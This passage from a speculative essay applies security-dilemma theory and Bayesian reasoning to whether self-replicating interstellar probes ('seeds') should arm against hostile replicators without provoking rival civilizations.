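A rival would also have to count the mirrors, because about 17,000 of them side by side would work as well as a single mirror 130 km wide. Jervis described how governments draw conclusions from the number of weapons a rival has. In January 1939, for instance, Neville Chamberlain told Mussolini that Germany's forces were already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what it could want more weapons for. This argument requires some idea of how much force defense requires. Nobody knows how many berserkers a seed might have to fight, so a seed preparing for the worst could look the same as one preparing for conquest.

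The rival could do its counting from a safe distance. To see a mirror 130 km wide as more than a point from four light-years away, it would need a telescope about 350 km across, which it could build from many small mirrors spread far apart. If the seed built its own large telescopes the same way, they would be easy to tell from weapons, because the gaps between the mirrors would spoil a laser beam.

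A weapon's position can also help show whether it is defensive, but the existing legal rule is a poor model. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) explains that Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bans weapons of mass destruction in Earth orbit but does not necessarily ban other weapons there. It forbids military bases, fortifications and weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies. A similar rule for seeds could allow some lasers in orbit while forbidding short-range interceptors dug into a moon, even though the interceptors would threaten a rival much less.

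Before the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson wanted merchant ships to carry guns only at the stern, so that they could fire at a pursuer but not start a fight. A probe could similarly keep a solid shade between its laser and each rival's star. If each shade blocked a patch of sky one degree in radius, the laser would lose only about one part in 13,000 of its field of fire per rival. However, an attacker who knew about the gap could approach through it. The probe could also remove the shade. Because the laser beam travels at the same speed as the light showing the removal, the rival would get only as much warning as the removal took.

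A rival could also treat secrecy as a sign that weapons are offensive. Jervis observed that weapons that rely on surprise are almost always offensive, which is why many countries ban concealed weapons. In space, though, hiding is also one of the best defences, and a rival that discovered a spare factory hidden for protection would still have good reason to suspect a planned attack.

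## How carrying weapons changes what rivals believe

A rival can see through telescopes that a seed has a laser, but not what the seed means to do with it, so it also has to judge the seed itself. If seeing weapons makes the rival think worse of the seed, the rival is more likely to strike first. That added risk is *a* in the crude rule for weighing weapons.

### When restraint is convincing

The political scientist Charles Glaser, writing in GW Research (2011), divides states into those that want only to be secure and "greedy" ones that want to change the status quo. A state is usually unsure which kind it faces. Glaser explains in *Fear factor* (2024) that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but that an insecure one poses a harder problem because of the security dilemma.

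A promise of peace does little to reassure rivals, because an aggressor would make the same promise. Restraint in arming can help if an aggressor would lose more by it than a peaceful state would. Critics see a "Goldilocks problem", because any gesture risky enough to convince a rival is too dangerous to make, and an aggressor could fake anything safer. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) gave the standard answer, which is that reassurance can work if trustworthy actors will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

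Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out Kydd's model with these payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff to a peaceful actor | Payoff to an aggressor |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits a partner that cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the partner exploits it | −1 | −1 |

Both kinds lose equally if a partner exploits them, but only an aggressor does better by exploiting than by cooperating. The two sides play twice, and the stakes in the first round are α times those in the second. Let *t*, below one half, be the chance that the partner is peaceful. An aggressor that pretends to cooperate gives up α in the first round for an expected 2*t* in the second, so it pretends only if α is below 2*t*. A peaceful actor gives up α(1 − 2*t*) for the same expected 2*t*. Cooperation therefore reveals peaceful intentions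 if

2*t* < α < 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*)

If *t* is one in three, the stakes of the first round can be anywhere from 0.67 to 2 times those of the second. If *t* is one in ten, the range is only 0.20 to 0.25. Kydd concluded that peaceful actors can always find a suitable gesture, however little they trust each other. A seed would have to find it without knowing how much the rival trusts it, and the range of suitable gestures is narrow when trust is low.

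Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for no more than two dollars a round. As the model predicts, peaceful pairs cooperated most often when the first round had intermediate stakes. Peaceful players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest, so cooperating was better evidence of peacefulness when the stakes were higher. But cooperation was much rarer than the model predicts. When players had only a one-in-three chance of meeting a peaceful partner, 60 to 80% of peaceful pairs ended in conflict even at intermediate stakes. Alien or artificial minds might calculate better than students do, but the result is a reason not to rely on the theory alone.

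Restraint can also leave a peaceful state too exposed. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery, 2006) argued that states can reveal their motives safely only if observers can tell defensive arms from offensive ones and neither kind has the advantage. If defence has the advantage, aggressors buy defensive arms too, and a peaceful state has to make large concessions to stand out. So in the most hopeful of Jervis's four worlds, a seed could protect itself with shields alone, but a rival would learn little from them, because an aggressor waiting to grow stronger would also build shields.

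Berserkers make restraint even more dangerous. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, lists four kinds of military restraint that scholars have proposed as signals of peaceful intent: cutting forces unilaterally, passing up easy expansion, signing arms control agreements, and forgoing offensive weapons even when they are the most efficient. All four can weaken a peaceful state against third parties, as giving up long-range weapons would weaken a seed against berserkers. If the state makes only small gestures to avoid this weakness, aggressors can easily copy them.

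Binding promises have a similar drawback. Kydd suggested that leaders could commit themselves to peace by publicly supporting a pacifist ideology, because their citizens would then punish them for aggression. Yoder replies that such a commitment would also hinder them from acting against hostile third parties. A pledge strict enough to satisfy every rival would stop a probe from hunting hostile replicators. The probe also has no citizens to punish it for breaking the pledge.

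### What seeing weapons should tell a rival

Bayes' rule shows how much a rival should change its mind when it sees weapons. Suppose 20% of seeds are aggressive and all of those carry weapons. If *q* is the share of peaceful seeds that also carry them, the chance that an armed seed is aggressive is

*P*(aggressive, given weapons) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*q*)

Carrying weapons hurts a peaceful seed's reputation more when few other peaceful seeds carry them. Suppose 80 of every 100 seeds are peaceful and 20 are aggressive, and all the aggressive ones are armed. If 90% of the peaceful seeds also arm because they fear berserkers, 72 peaceful seeds carry weapons, and seeing weapons raises a rival's estimate that a seed is aggressive only from 20% to 22%. If just 10% of them arm, only eight of the 28 armed seeds are peaceful, and the estimate rises to 71%.

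A rival reasons badly if it assumes the worst whenever it can't tell what weapons are for. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, points out that an observer that has learned nothing new should not change its assessment. Jervis gave reasons why a peaceful state might want offensive weapons, and Glaser adds that the threat of a counterattack can help deter an enemy. A rival should raise its estimate of *q* as it recognizes more such reasons.

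A rival that knows it is harmless can still grow more suspicious if it thinks the seed may know this too, because it then sees fewer innocent reasons for the seed to arm. Drawing on Kydd's work, Glaser notes that this possibility is enough to start a spiral of growing hostility between two states that want only security. A shared fear of berserkers can prevent the spiral by giving the seed another innocent reason to arm.

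But aggressors can give the same reason. Yoder describes how states with hostile aims blame their behaviour on motives that matter less to the observer. Nazi Germany claimed that it only wanted to reunite ethnic Germans, and after the Second World War the Soviet Union blamed its conduct in Eastern Europe on insecurity and temporary military needs. An aggressive seed would say that its fleet was for fighting berserkers, and this excuse is more believable when the danger is more real. When 90% of peaceful seeds arm, aggressors can build weapons openly and still look much like other seeds.

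Some rivals may be too cautious for these differences to matter. In Lane's *Self-Preservation and Information*, a very long-lived civilization would take even remote threats seriously and would probably choose to act first. Lane compares this to Vice President Dick Cheney's view that the United States should treat a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon as a certainty when deciding how to respond. A rival that attacked whenever its suspicion passed 1% would attack an armed seed whether its suspicion was 22% or 71%. Weapons make a first strike more likely only if they push the rival's suspicion past its threshold for attacking.

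### What going unarmed proves

If every aggressor carries weapons, an unarmed seed must be peaceful. But an aggressor with a short breakout time can arrive unarmed, look harmless, and build weapons later. The table shows what happens if half of the aggressors do this.

| Peaceful seeds that arm | Aggressors that arm | Suspicion of an armed seed | Suspicion of an unarmed seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | All | 22% | 0% |
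| 10% | All | 71% | 0% |
| 90% | Half | 12% | 56% |
| 10% | Half | 56% | 12% |

In the third row, most peaceful seeds carry weapons against berserkers, so an unarmed seed looks more suspicious than an armed one. It is more likely than not to be an aggressor trying to look harmless. Even if only 10% of peaceful seeds carry weapons, a rival that attacks any seed with a 1% chance of being an aggressor would spare an unarmed one only if fewer than about 4% of aggressors were unarmed.

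A seed's growth weakens the signal further. Yoder explains that a rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it wants, because hostility would provoke stronger states into stopping its rise. In the early 2000s, American observers had trouble judging China's intentions partly because even a hostile China would have cooperated at that stage. A newly landed seed is an extreme case because its power may grow a millionfold from one gigawatt, so its early behaviour is weak evidence of how it will act later.

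The rival also has to judge from old information. In Lane's example, a civilization 100 light-years away receives signals sent from Earth in the 2020s and cannot tell whether humanity has since become dangerous. Even if the rival knew the seed's present goals, those goals could change. Glaser notes that a state can never be sure a neighbour will not become greedier, since leaders cannot bind their successors. A seed's successors are copies that might likewise drift from the original.

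Yoder mentions two ways for the stronger side to learn more. It can apply some containment to every rising state, however well it behaves, so that pretending brings less reward. Or it can withdraw from a region and watch what the rising state does when unconstrained. A rival could keep all newcomers out of the nearest planetary systems, or leave one system unguarded and see whether a seed seizes it. Between stars, the second approach would take decades, and an aggressor that recognized the test could wait.

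### A rule for deciding

In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser asks whether building up arms is the best way for a state to achieve security and protect its other vital interests. If so, arming can be justified even when it might provoke a war. For a seed, the choice comes down to comparing two risks. It should arm if

*b* × *l* > *r* × *a*

Here *b* and *r* are again the chances of meeting a berserker and a rival, and *a* is the added chance that the rival strikes first. The only change from the crude rule is that *l*, the share of the seed's value that weapons would save from a berserker, replaces the improvement in the seed's chance of survival. The rule can now include damage to a settlement that survives. The right side treats a rival's strike as a total loss.

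With *b* at 1%, *l* at 60% and *r* at 5%, the left side is 0.6%. The two sides are equal if weapons add 12 percentage points to the chance of a first strike. If weapons add only 5 points, the right side is 0.25% and the seed should arm, but if they add 20, it is 1% and the seed should go unarmed.

These terms are not independent, because a greater fear of berserkers also leads more peaceful seeds to arm, which makes weapons weaker evidence of aggression. Suppose all aggressors carry weapons, and the chance that a rival strikes is half the probability it assigns to the seed being an aggressor. Arming then raises the chance of a strike by about 11 percentage points if 90% of peaceful seeds arm, and by about 36 points if 10% do. With the other values unchanged, the seed should arm in the first case and go unarmed in the second.

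If more than about 79% of peaceful seeds carry weapons, the rest should arm too, because weapons then attract little suspicion. Below that share, even the armed ones would do better without weapons. Either custom could therefore sustain itself, and a civilization could choose wrongly by following the one its rival does not expect. A rival that has never seen another seed has no data on how many are armed, so it would probably judge by its own fear of berserkers.

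Other links between the terms are harder to quantify. If intelligent life is common, *b* and *r* may both be high, but successful berserkers would lower *r* by killing the rivals. A frightened rival may refuse to help the seed against a berserker, which would make the seed's own weapons more valuable just as they become more provocative. The rival may also build more weapons, as in the arms race between two species of probes. Any armed seed that turns into a berserker raises *b* for everyone.

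The same terms show when aggressors would refuse to copy an unarmed seed. Suppose they face the same risks from berserkers and rivals as peaceful seeds do, but also lose *g*, the value of the conquests that they have to postpone. Then peaceful seeds go unarmed and aggressors do not if

*b* × *l* < *r* × *a* < *b* × *l* + *g*

If weapons add 20 percentage points to the chance of a first strike, *g* must be more than 0.4% of what the seed is worth. A seed might lose that much by arriving unarmed if its industry needs 30,000 years to build an arsenal, but it loses almost nothing if the industry needs two and a half years. In that case, aggressors would go unarmed whenever peaceful seeds did.

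A rule based on average losses also fails if the designers count destruction as infinitely bad. The blog post *Broadcasting in the Dark Forest* models a species deciding whether to reveal itself, and finds that it should never do so if its well-being falls without limit as it nears annihilation. In the model, the species is perfectly safe if it hides. A seed risks destruction whether or not it carries weapons, so its average loss would be infinite either way and the rule could not rank the two choices. The designers could still choose the option with the lower overall chance of destruction.

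### Keeping protection at less cost in trust

Some measures might reduce *a* without giving up most of what weapons protect.

The seed could cap the number and range of its weapons at levels that a rival can check. The rival could count mirrors and estimate the seed's power use from its waste heat. But an aggressor could evade these checks by storing spare mirrors in pieces underground or running a large power plant well below capacity. Because of the light delay, the rival could also see only that the seed respected the cap in the past. The cap still gives the rival some warning, equal to the time the seed would need to break out of it. Starting from ten trillion watts, the seed would need about 16 doublings to reach the power needed to deflect a million-tonne rock, which would take 16 years if its industry doubles every year.

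A cap on weapons can also favour the side that proposes it. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the Reagan and Bush administrations built arms reductions with Moscow around their own idea of strategic stability, laying the basis for agreements that supported American military primacy. Yoder says that a limit reveals peaceful intentions only if it favours the other side, since an aggressor would also sign one that gave it an advantage. A probe that capped its interceptors but not the power of its lasers would therefore not reassure its rivals.

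Keeping weapons out of other planetary systems would reassure rivals about attacks by ships, though not by lasers. On Hart's figures, the seed would give up about 12 systems by leaving every star within ten light-years of a rival empty. Ships launched from the edge of that zone at a tenth of light speed would take 100 years to arrive. The rival would see the launch ten years after it happened, which would give it 90 years of warning. It could also watch the zone for engine flames and warm factories, and would have the most recent view of the nearest systems. An aggressor could still slip in small, cold craft or send an apparently civilian copy that armed itself later. Berserkers could also settle in the empty systems, so somebody would have to keep watch there.

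A seed could also wait to arm until it had confirmed that a berserker was present. The rival would first see no weapons, and later a build-up together with evidence of the berserker. But an aggressor could forge that evidence, or use a real berserker as an excuse to build far more than it needed. The rival could check the claim by searching its own records for the berserker's engine flame, but only if its telescopes had been pointing the right way.

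Waiting to arm also puts the seed at a military disadvantage. Legro, writing about Soviet military doctrine under Gorbachev, observed that preventing a war may mean delaying the steps that prepare forces to fight one. Suppose a seed needs 30 years to arm, and the berserkers start with one probe and double every ten years. The seed will face eight berserkers if it starts arming immediately, or 32 if it first spends 20 years asking a rival ten light-years away to agree. If the seed could arm faster, waiting would be safer, but its lack of weapons would reassure rivals less.

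Sharing warnings would let both sides watch for berserkers without adding weapons. Glaser (2003), in *Structural Realism in a more complex world*, argues that international institutions can supply information and give states a way to signal benign motives. A rival could check the seed's reports against its own telescope observations. But an aggressor could send accurate reports for centuries and then leave out its own launches. Honest reporting requires so little sacrifice that the reports alone would prove little about the sender's motives. Images of the seed's installations would reveal more, but a berserker that intercepted them could use them too.

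A radio warning travels no faster than the light from the event, so it helps only if the seed noticed something that the rival missed. It is most useful against slow ships. Some rivals may not take part. Lane expects a cautious civilization to avoid repeated communication because doing so would reveal its location.

Joint defence would go further by stationing one of the rival's probes at the seed's base. The probe could inspect the weapons every day and hold one of two keys needed to fire them beyond the planetary system. The rival at home would still receive the probe's reports ten years late, so the probe would need authority to act alone. An aggressor could show the probe one arsenal while building another, or capture it and forge its reports. West Germany is a rough precedent: it reassured France before rearming in the 1950s, then placed its new forces under NATO command.

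Alliances can also encourage fighting. *Fighting to Be Friends* uses a formal model to show that a state can win a powerful patron's trust by taking a harder line with the patron's enemies, and that this can lead to war. By entering the Korean War, for example, China eased Soviet doubts about its reliability. A seed trying to prove itself as an ally might fire on a visitor it was unsure about and would otherwise leave alone.

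Starting such a partnership would be slow. According to a summary of Sandberg's talk *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, deals are harder when the parties are too far apart to act simultaneously. One side has to take the first risk and wait years to learn whether the other kept its word. Lane adds that tit-for-tat, answering each move in kind, fails if the parties cannot interpret each other's actions, because a single mistake can start an endless series of reprisals.

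Kydd's model suggests beginning with small exchanges. At ten light-years, five rounds of message and reply would take a century, and a probe travelling at a tenth of light speed would need another century to arrive. To get a rival's help during the 500 years of building its factory, a seed would therefore have to start negotiating soon after landing, when it had little to offer and the rival had the least evidence about how the seed would behave.
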